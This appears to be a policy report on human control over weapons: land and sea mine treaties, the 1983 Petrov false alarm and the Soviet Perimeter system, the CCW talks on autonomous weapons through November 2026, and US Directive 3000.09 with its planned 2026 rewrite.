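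In a note included in the United Nations' *Notification of Withdrawal* (2025), Estonia's foreign ministry wrote that Russia's war against Ukraine had made Estonia much less secure and that the country needed "the broadest possible flexibility of action". It assumed that anti-personnel mines, combined with other weapons, could significantly delay an invading force. The ministry did not complain that other parties had broken the ban. Estonia had followed it for two decades even though Russia, its most dangerous neighbour, had never accepted it, and withdrew when it thought an invasion had become more likely.

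Not every state that felt threatened by Russia left the mine ban treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Lebanon joined during a conflict, and the treaty now has 162 parties, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). But the states that left faced few consequences. The remaining parties expressed "regret" in the report of their December 2025 meeting, and Abramson writes that New Zealand, speaking for several countries, found this wording too mild.

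A state at war cannot leave the treaty until the war ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. According to The National's summary of the Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey, Ukraine, though still a party, has been making and using anti-personnel mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones.

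The states that left the treaty are now rearming. Poland wants almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. This figure shows the harm mines do to civilians, but it can't be used to measure the effect of the European withdrawals, because most of the Baltic states' time outside the treaty came after 2025 and the countries with the most casualties, Myanmar and Syria, had never joined.

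The time limit set in 1996 has lasted better than the ban. All five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty were parties to Amended Protocol II at the time, and leaving the treaty did not release them from the protocol. In December 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits that had kept American mines out of most wars. He let senior commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time, but still distinguished them from mines that don't expire. Without inspections, though, nobody can be sure that armies at war respect the time limit.

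### Launch on warning and the alarm of 1983

Nuclear planners feared losing their missiles before they could fire them, because both the United States and the Soviet Union kept many in silos whose positions the other side knew. Launch on warning means firing these missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. Suppose officers need 5 minutes to confirm the warning and another 5 to send the order and launch their own missiles. That leaves 20 minutes to find the president, explain the situation and reach a decision. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, which would leave 2. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

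Under launch on warning, a person still gives the order but relies on warnings from machines. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

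Unlike the person in the room with the light bulb, Petrov had a second source of information, an idea of what a real attack would look like, and a few minutes to think. He was also allowed to tell his superiors that the machine was wrong.

But Petrov could not launch anything, and several people stood between him and a launch order. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine. Much of the story also comes from the account he gave years later. The incident is good evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, but it is little help in estimating how often people do.

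### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also prepared for a strike that killed its leaders before they could respond. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", went on duty in 1985. Former insiders describe it as working in five steps:

1. The high command switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
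3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If it has detected explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers go ahead, they fire command rockets, which broadcast a launch order to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country.

Outsiders can be confident that Perimeter existed and that it used command rockets. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. The officers' role is less certain because the evidence comes from a few witnesses, mainly Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system and was a source for David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). According to Hoffman, Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Russia has not released enough information for anyone to confirm how the system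 works today.

Even if the officers are there, they may not have much control. They would be underground, cut off from their superiors, with little information except the sensors' report that their country had been destroyed. Their ability to refuse to launch matters, but they could hardly check whether the report was true.

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who trusted that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching within minutes. Automating retaliation would then give people more time to judge whether an attack was real, when a mistake like the one in 1983 could start a war. The argument depends on the sensors not mistaking some other disaster for a nuclear attack, and on the system reassuring a leader in a crisis. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter the United States.

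### What nuclear states have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Software could produce the warning, judge it reliable and recommend a response without contradicting the Lima statement, as long as a person gave the order.

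American law goes somewhat further than the Lima statement. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 states that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of keeping a human in the loop when the country uses nuclear weapons. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, who helped write it, sent Donald Trump a letter on 15 September 2026 asking him to get the same commitment from Xi, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*. Xi had affirmed much the same thing with Biden less than two years earlier, so the request suggests that the two lawmakers gave that statement little weight.

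After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke only of making sure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The word "major" could also exclude a ship's gun shooting down a missile, or almost any single drone strike.

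On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. The three leaders did not mention AI or who decides on a launch. They set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of late 2026, the Lima statement seems to stand, in that neither government has publicly withdrawn it. But it is one sentence agreed by two countries, and the three largest nuclear powers passed up an obvious chance to adopt it jointly.

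States gave up very little by making these pledges. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can lose its silos and still retaliate, which makes waiting for a person to decide much less dangerous. Leaders also have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. In the game between two states, this is the case where automating is so dangerous that each side does better by waiting, whatever the other does. A government can make such a promise without trusting its rival or having any means of checking on it. Its willingness to do so is little evidence of whether it would accept a delay in missile defence, where waiting could mean losing a ship.

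### The cases compared

| | Sea mines (1907) | Time limits on land mines (1996) | Ban on anti-personnel mines (1997) | Human decision on nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missiles yes, fully automatic launch not as far as is known |
| Military value | High | High | Low for most parties, higher for those fearing invasion | High for fast warning, low for automatic launch |
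| Did the rule slow the weapon? | No | No | Yes, a person had to set off each charge | Yes, by minutes |
| Could others check? | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Hardly at all |
| Did it survive a new threat? | Never formally applied in a war | Still in force, compliance uncertain | Five states left, 162 parties remain | Not yet tested |

Five states left the 1997 mine ban because they had come to expect greater losses from obeying it, even though it is the easiest of these limits to check. Outsiders can watch a state destroy its stockpile and can see a factory start making mines again, so the five states could see what others were doing. Ease of checking therefore does not decide which rules last. A government that feels safe may accept human approval for a weapon it hardly needs, then drop the requirement when it expects an attack.

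None of the four rules required a defensive weapon to wait for a human decision when an attack was seconds away. The nuclear pledges come closest, but they concern retaliation, which can wait if enough missiles survive the attack. The limits on use that governments accepted for mines are the only encouraging precedents for a ship's gun or a tank's protection system.

Four cases are too few to separate one cause from another. The mine ban differs from the 1996 time limits in its burden on armies, its membership, and how strongly campaigners pushed for it. Any of these differences could explain why the two rules fared differently.

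The choice of cases also matters. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine should not normally sink a merchant ship before bringing its crew to safety. To obey, the submarine had to surface and give up its surprise, which made attacks considerably slower and more dangerous for it. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Including this case in the table makes the historical record much less favourable to rules that make a weapon wait. The nuclear record is biased the other way, since people can study the false alarms of the Cold War only because none of them ended in nuclear war.

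A mine, unlike a software setting, also has to be manufactured. Finland left the mine ban in January 2026 and does not expect to produce mines until 2028, so its neighbours have years of notice. They would have no notice of a change to a drone's software. Because governments can reverse a limit on software so quickly, they may agree to one more readily, but their rivals have less reason to rely on it.

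## The diplomatic record: what states agreed in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013, states in Geneva have argued mostly about which words should describe the human role in autonomous weapons and how much those words should require. They have never agreed on a numerical limit like the one they set for scattered mines in 1996. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

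### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013, and later that year the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. After informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of diplomats, lawyers and officers. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, under which the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and people can't hand responsibility for obeying it to a machine. According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, a post on West Point's law-of-war blog, Articles of War, the United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since.

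The principles refer to "human-machine interaction" and do not use the word "meaningful". The interaction may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life, so a government could claim to meet this principle by testing a weapon thoroughly, even if nobody watched it in combat.

In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to draft the content first and leave open whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it during the talks. In September 2026 he told the parties that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

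The rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American "judgment" with the campaigners' "control" and let the amount of control depend on the situation. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from a women's peace organisation, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether this meant a person must always be involved when the weapon selects and engages a target, or whether control could be indirect and come beforehand. If control can come beforehand, a captain who restricts a gun to one sector and leaves it on automatic is exercising it. Otherwise, much of today's missile defence would break the rule whenever it runs on automatic.

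The phrase also lost legal force while states debated its meaning. The version of 8 November 2024 included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, no longer includes the ban. It says that control "is needed" to ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law, and that states "should" ensure such control through a list of measures. A state would have broken the earlier rule by using a weapon without control. The later wording makes control a means of obeying other rules, so a state that thinks it can obey them with very little control can argue that it needs no more.

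### What the December draft asked for

Because the December draft covers only weapons that can engage targets without human intervention, the control it called for can't have meant approving every shot. The GGE on LAWS listed five measures:

1. A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethics.
2. Effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, for example through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements.
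3. Mission parameters that the system can't significantly change without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
4. A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.
5. A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

Most of these are limits on use, or can work as such. The captain in the earlier missile example could meet all five and still keep the gun on automatic for the whole eleven seconds. The draft was also provisional, because under the group's rule no part of it had consensus until the whole text did.

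The drafts of June and July 2026 were stronger in requiring that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, words that the December draft doesn't contain. But they were weaker because the chair had dropped the restriction to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for restricting targets again, this time to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. An autonomous weapon could strike the bus after it had stopped being a lawful target, whereas a tank is much less likely to change its status.

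### What the final report left out

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It stopped the clock on the final evening and adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The right-hand column below gives the report's content as the chair, governments and the Red Cross described it the following week, according to the United Nations transcript.

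| | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control, to comply with international law | Control and human judgement, to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Absent |
| Effects nobody can foresee | Ban on using the weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited | No such ban |
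| Changes during a mission | No significant change without human intervention | Absent |
| Legal review after a modification | Required if the change affects targeting | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Absent, but included by June 2026 | Absent |
| Responsibility | People and states stay accountable, not machines | Kept |

Brazil complained that all the earlier versions of the rolling text had referred to predictability and reliability. The December version did not, so those words were a late addition that other states then removed.

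An operator needs to know how predictable and reliable a weapon will be in the conditions at hand. Suppose a loitering munition picks the right kind of vehicle 98% of the time on a dry test range but only 80% of the time in snow. An officer who knows only the first figure can't judge a winter attack properly. A reliability requirement would have given that officer a reason to demand the second. The final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. But according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had weakened this requirement on 3 September, from ensuring that people understand these things to ensuring only that they "can be understood". An accurate manual might therefore be enough, even if nobody has read it.

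Explainability would help an operator before a strike by showing why the machine chose an object. Traceability would let investigators reconstruct afterwards what the machine detected and what the operator saw. Without traceability, operators who had only a bad recommendation to go on may be unable to prove that.

The rule on mission parameters protected the link between an order and its result. An officer might send a munition to look for radar vehicles in an area 5 km across. If the software learns in flight to treat any truck with a mast as a radar, the attack that follows is not the one the officer approved. Legal reviews after modifications deal with the same problem over a longer period. A software update can change what a weapon recognises as a target, but its crew may still rely on a review of the old version.

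The loss of the ban on unforeseeable effects is harder to measure. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC described the ban as reflecting that law, so a government lawyer could say that nothing has changed. But with the ban in a common text, an officer could have refused an order because nobody could foresee what the weapon would hit. Now the officer has to argue from more general rules. The reference to ethics would have given some support to an officer who considered a strike lawful but wrong, although "due regard" is a weak duty.

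The phrase for the human role may have changed as well. In December, "human" applied to both judgement and control. In the United Nations transcript, the United States, Brazil, Norway and the Red Cross all describe the final wording as "control and human judgment". If they were repeating it exactly, "human" no longer clearly applies to control. States had argued about this during the last session. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation defended "human control" because weighing civilian harm takes human reasoning and because a court needs to know who was responsible. Italy described the control in the final report as exercised "directly or indirectly", which would answer the chair's 2025 question in favour of the captain who sets limits beforehand.

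### Who made the cuts

The public record shows when the text became weaker but is less clear about who weakened it. On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a new draft, from which he had deleted a paragraph under which states would not make or acquire weapons they couldn't use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations refused "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already existed.

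Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability, which shows that they were still in that draft with a day and a half left. Switzerland called the text the minimum it needed, and Brazil called further dilution "untenable". Belgium thought any further changes should strengthen the text. The United States saw the remaining work as a technical matter of stating the law accurately, and Russia wanted more "fine-tuning". The chair then moved the paragraphs on human control into informal talks, and all these governments accepted the weaker text the next night.

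Austria later blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, named Russia and the United States among the states responsible. It said the changes cut references to design and development and narrowed the text from international law in general to the law of war. Norway, Ireland and Cuba publicly described most of the same changes, so there is little doubt about what was cut. How far the legal scope narrowed is less certain, because the chair described the text as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict". That may be slightly wider than the law of war, but it would still leave out police and border guards in peacetime.

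The most detailed account of the final day comes from unnamed sources. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises a Washington Post article of 26 September, which drew on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the newspaper had seen. By this account, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten legal experts, spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after the organisers had switched off the cameras and asked campaigners to leave. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

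That last claim is uncertain. The December draft has no such requirement, and one would have been odd in a text about weapons that choose targets without an operator. None of the governments that listed their regrets the following week mentioned it. The sources may have meant the rule that a person must authorise changes to the mission or its targets, which Norway listed as missing. Or a review requirement may have appeared briefly in a late draft. If so, it was the only provision reportedly cut that would clearly have slowed a weapon down.

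### What governments want, and why

Russia accepts human control but not a common definition of it. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said in September that control is important for obeying the law of war and that each state should choose the forms and methods. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. On this view, Russia could count a single order at the start of a mission as human control, and no other state would have grounds to object.

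The United States praised the report's paragraphs on control as a critical advance. It wants the group to keep working out how existing law applies, with more meeting days, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. One reason is that technology and practice are changing quickly. Another is that states have joined different treaties, as its delegate said in the United Nations transcript of 3 September. A sentence that only restates the law for Austria could therefore impose a new duty on the United States, which never ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with many of the detailed rules on attacks.

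Türkiye, which hasn't joined that protocol either, had the same concern. According to a United Nations transcript, it stated for the record on 4 September that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The argument about treaties is fair for sentences that state a legal duty, but it is a weaker reason for leaving reliability out of a non-binding report, unless a government fears that courts and allies will later treat the report as a standard.

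Israel gave fewer reasons in public. It called the CCW the right forum and insisted that the outcome did not prejudge the nature of any future rule. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opposing binding rules in November.

Britain wants a process that draws on legal, military and technical experts and keeps broad support, and it asked that the text be "legally and operationally sound". Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The summary also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Some of these governments may be willing to negotiate a protocol without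 promising to be bound by it.

China told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW by consensus, and Antena 3 lists it among the states open to a protocol. This position may commit China to little. Its 2022 working paper described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. If a ban covered only weapons with all these features, it would apply to weapons that hardly any armed force would want to buy.

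Austria and Brazil want a binding protocol to the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria argued that armed forces are adopting the technology quickly and that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. It added that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Brazil also rejected simply extending the group's mandate and thought that negotiators could fill the gaps in the report. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, partly because it fears that governments will go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Pakistan told the conference in November that the convention's credibility depended on a single decision.

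The main difficulty for this group is that the states best able to build the weapons may stay out of a treaty. Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but has said it doubts a treaty would be effective without those states. Supporters of a treaty can answer that the mine ban changed the behaviour of many states even though the largest military powers never joined. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because a country that gives them up may fear having to face them.

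The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes part as an observer and can't vote. It asks for more than most governments do, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't risk breaking the law, because the machine has to recognise civilians as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to reach police forces and criminals. Its proposals would still let a gun fire automatically at missiles, so they don't conflict with the armed forces' best argument for speed.

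### How many states want negotiations

In September 2025, 42 states delivered a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations, at the session covered by Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, 66 of them CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In September 2026, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 are about 55% of the CCW's 128 parties, which would be enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

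In October 2026, 163 states voted in New York for a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The vote took place in the First Committee, the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee, and the Red Cross cited it in November, according to A News. That is more than twice the 76 states that had declared themselves ready to begin negotiations on a particular draft, but the resolution binds nobody. The General Assembly also has 193 members, about 65 of which are outside the CCW. Even if all of those voted in favour, nearly 100 of the 163 must have been CCW parties. This is consistent with InfoCom's report that roughly 100 countries sought binding rules at the November conference.

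### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference, which the CCW's parties hold every five years or so, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Løvold, who supports a treaty, followed the drafting from outside the closed meetings. He describes the wording as changing in these steps:

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
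| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

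According to Løvold, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The objection to the second phrase is striking because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

The majority gave way because it had more to lose from failure. The expert group's mandate was ending, so without a decision the talks would have stopped. Supporters of a treaty preferred a weak mandate to none, and a government willing to accept no mandate had little reason to compromise. Each concession also became the starting point for the next round. The majority could have threatened to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s, but some of its members disliked this option. South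 Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, had warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia weakened the text together and both got what they wanted. According to Antena 3, diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans had sought a compromise. American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of weapons that same week, but hesitated to accept a binding treaty. Both accounts could be true if the Americans wanted an agreement but wanted it to be weak.

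The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas in November 2026 states left the type of instrument open and no longer said that it would prohibit or restrict anything. The expert group now has two years to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The parties would then have to adopt it by consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block it again.

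### Did a vague word help?

The case for a word as open as "meaningful" is that it let governments with very different aims begin talking. If the first proposal had required a person to approve every shot, states with missile defences would probably have refused to discuss it. Thirteen years later, every party to the CCW, including Russia and the United States, has accepted that some form of control is needed.

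The objection to it is that states can accept a vague word without changing anything. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the September report for affirming the need for meaningful human control and called this the decisive point, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the same passages added nothing to existing law. Both could claim success because the report doesn't specify how much control is enough. Other campaigners were less pleased. During the final session, the peace group PEACEMOMO helped run an event whose title, as listed by UNODA, included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

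Vagueness also gave states a reason to delete terms. The chair acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph, apparently the one on predictability and reliability, because states did not share an interpretation of them. He kept the terms and tried to define them more closely, but they were gone the next night. "Control" stayed, although it has no shared interpretation either, probably because a government can always claim to have control, whereas engineers can test whether a weapon is reliable, so a state could fail that requirement.

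The vague word therefore seems to have helped in the early years, when the aim was to get everyone to accept the principle, but it did harm once the group started drafting rules. The ban proposed in 2024 on weapons without appropriate control would have depended on a phrase that nobody had defined, and a cautious government could reasonably refuse to sign that. More precise wording might not have done better, though, since the clauses on mission changes and later legal reviews were fairly precise and also disappeared.

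### An emptied promise or a first floor

Critics can argue that the group weakened the requirement of human control by keeping it while cutting provisions that would have given people the means to exercise it. The provisions on predictability and explainability concerned what an operator knows, and the rule on mission changes concerned an operator's authority. The December draft had no provision for a minimum time to decide. The Red Cross welcomed the consensus but called the report a "missed opportunity" because it restates general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who build and use the weapons.

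The other reading is that states have agreed on a first common minimum. A post on the Articles of War blog concedes that the report does little more than repeat existing law, but argues that it gave states time to understand the weapons. States also agreed on a definition of the weapons for the first time, which may prove more useful than the paragraphs on control. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A munition that can attack on its own would therefore be covered even if its manufacturer promised that an operator would always approve the strike. The definition would cover a missile sent to find any tanks in an area, but not one fired at a tank formation that the crew has picked out.

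But the definition leaves out the cases where human control is most likely to be hollowed out. If a machine can't fire until someone presses a button, a human operator intervenes, so the weapon isn't autonomous under it. The report therefore wouldn't cover the person in the room with the light bulb or decision-support systems.

It is hard to find a weapon or practice that was acceptable before September 2026 and that the floor now rules out. Russia and Türkiye insist that there is none, and the Red Cross's criticism suggests the same. But "hollowing out" is too strong a term, because the December draft was provisional and no operator lost any information or authority when the group changed it. States declined to add safeguards, and whether they also remove existing ones depends on their national rules and on what they do in war.

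The record is evidence against one of the two ways a rule could fail, because no government in these talks defended weapons without any human control, and even Russia called control important. Governments did resist letting others define that control. The loss of speed can't explain much of this resistance, since testing for reliability, reviewing a software update and setting the mission's limits beforehand would take up almost none of the eleven seconds a ship's crew has.

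## National rules: what governments require of their own forces

The rules governments write for their own forces are better evidence of which restraints they will accept than the Geneva report, because officers answer to their own ministry and the report is not binding. The most detailed public example is the US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023.

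### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate, and the US government explained in 2018 that the right level differs between weapons and situations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, human judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. A captain who sets a ship's gun to fire automatically for the next hour has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody reviews the individual shots.

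Most of the directive is about procedure. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. These officials check several things:

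- The weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator.
- Testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it.
- Operators understand the controls and know how to switch functions off.
- Lawyers have reviewed it.

The weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms or intended targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

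Many weapons never go through this review. Here is how the 2023 directive applies to some typical cases:

| Weapon and use | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed warship, with an operator who can stop it | Supervised defence | No |
| A similar gun protecting an uncrewed vessel on operations | Supervised defence | No |
| Loitering munition sent against a truck the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
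| Loitering munition sent to find any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Naval mine | Outside the directive | No |

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how crews use it rather than on its hardware or software. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator selected. If a crew fired the same missile into an area full of other vehicles, it would be using the missile as an autonomous weapon.

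### The exemption for fast defence

The Pentagon exempts a defensive weapon from senior review if an operator supervises it, it selects only "materiel" targets, and it protects a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against a time-critical or saturation attack. A saturation attack uses so many missiles or drones that the defenders can't deal with them one at a time. "Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, but in American military usage it includes aircraft, so the exemption can cover a system that shoots at aircraft with people aboard.

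An exempt weapon must still pass ordinary tests and a legal review, and the standard of human judgment still applies. Its operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the exemption requires a human veto. The operator of a ship's gun who has eleven seconds to intervene might manage to use that veto, but the operator of a tank's protection system can veto only later shots.

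The Department of Defense widened the exemption in 2023. The 2012 version covered only the defence of crewed bases and platforms, and barred these weapons from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version also covers weapons stationed away from the base they protect and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. For uncrewed vehicles and vessels, the attack doesn't have to be time-critical or a saturation attack, which goes beyond the original argument for speed. Losing an uncrewed boat costs a navy money, but a mistaken shot in the boat's defence may kill as many people as one fired from a destroyer. In the commander's calculation, M is smaller but F may be the same, so waiting for approval should be the better choice more often.

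The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone from choosing new targets by itself after losing its radio link. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission matters less because a weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior review unless an exemption applies. But senior officials can approve such a mode, and the old rule left much less room for it.

Human Rights Watch (2013) read the first directive as a temporary ban on lethal force by fully autonomous weapons. Senior officials could approve exceptions. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version revised the policy but did not radically change it. In a Pentagon news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) also wrote that the core was unchanged. According to a statement that Breaking Defense quoted at the time, the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

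In some respects the directive is stricter than anything the United States accepted in Geneva. The Pentagon requires its own AI to be reliable and traceable, and the relevant staff must be able to audit a weapon's technology and get an explanation of it. American diplomats reportedly helped to remove the word "reliable" from the Geneva text in September 2026. The United States already imposes a reliability requirement on itself, so it seems to object to other states judging whether it has complied. The Pentagon also decides what counts as reliable enough. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission.

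Outsiders can't tell how often senior officials have approved or refused a weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon hasn't confirmed whether it has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress now requires a yearly report on approvals and deployments through 2029, and notice of every waiver. If waivers turn out to be common, the review will have been a much weaker restraint than the written policy suggests.

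### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline, 3 September, fell during the last session of the Geneva expert group. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the public doesn't know whether the rewrite is finished or what has changed. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it, but he doesn't have to tell the public.

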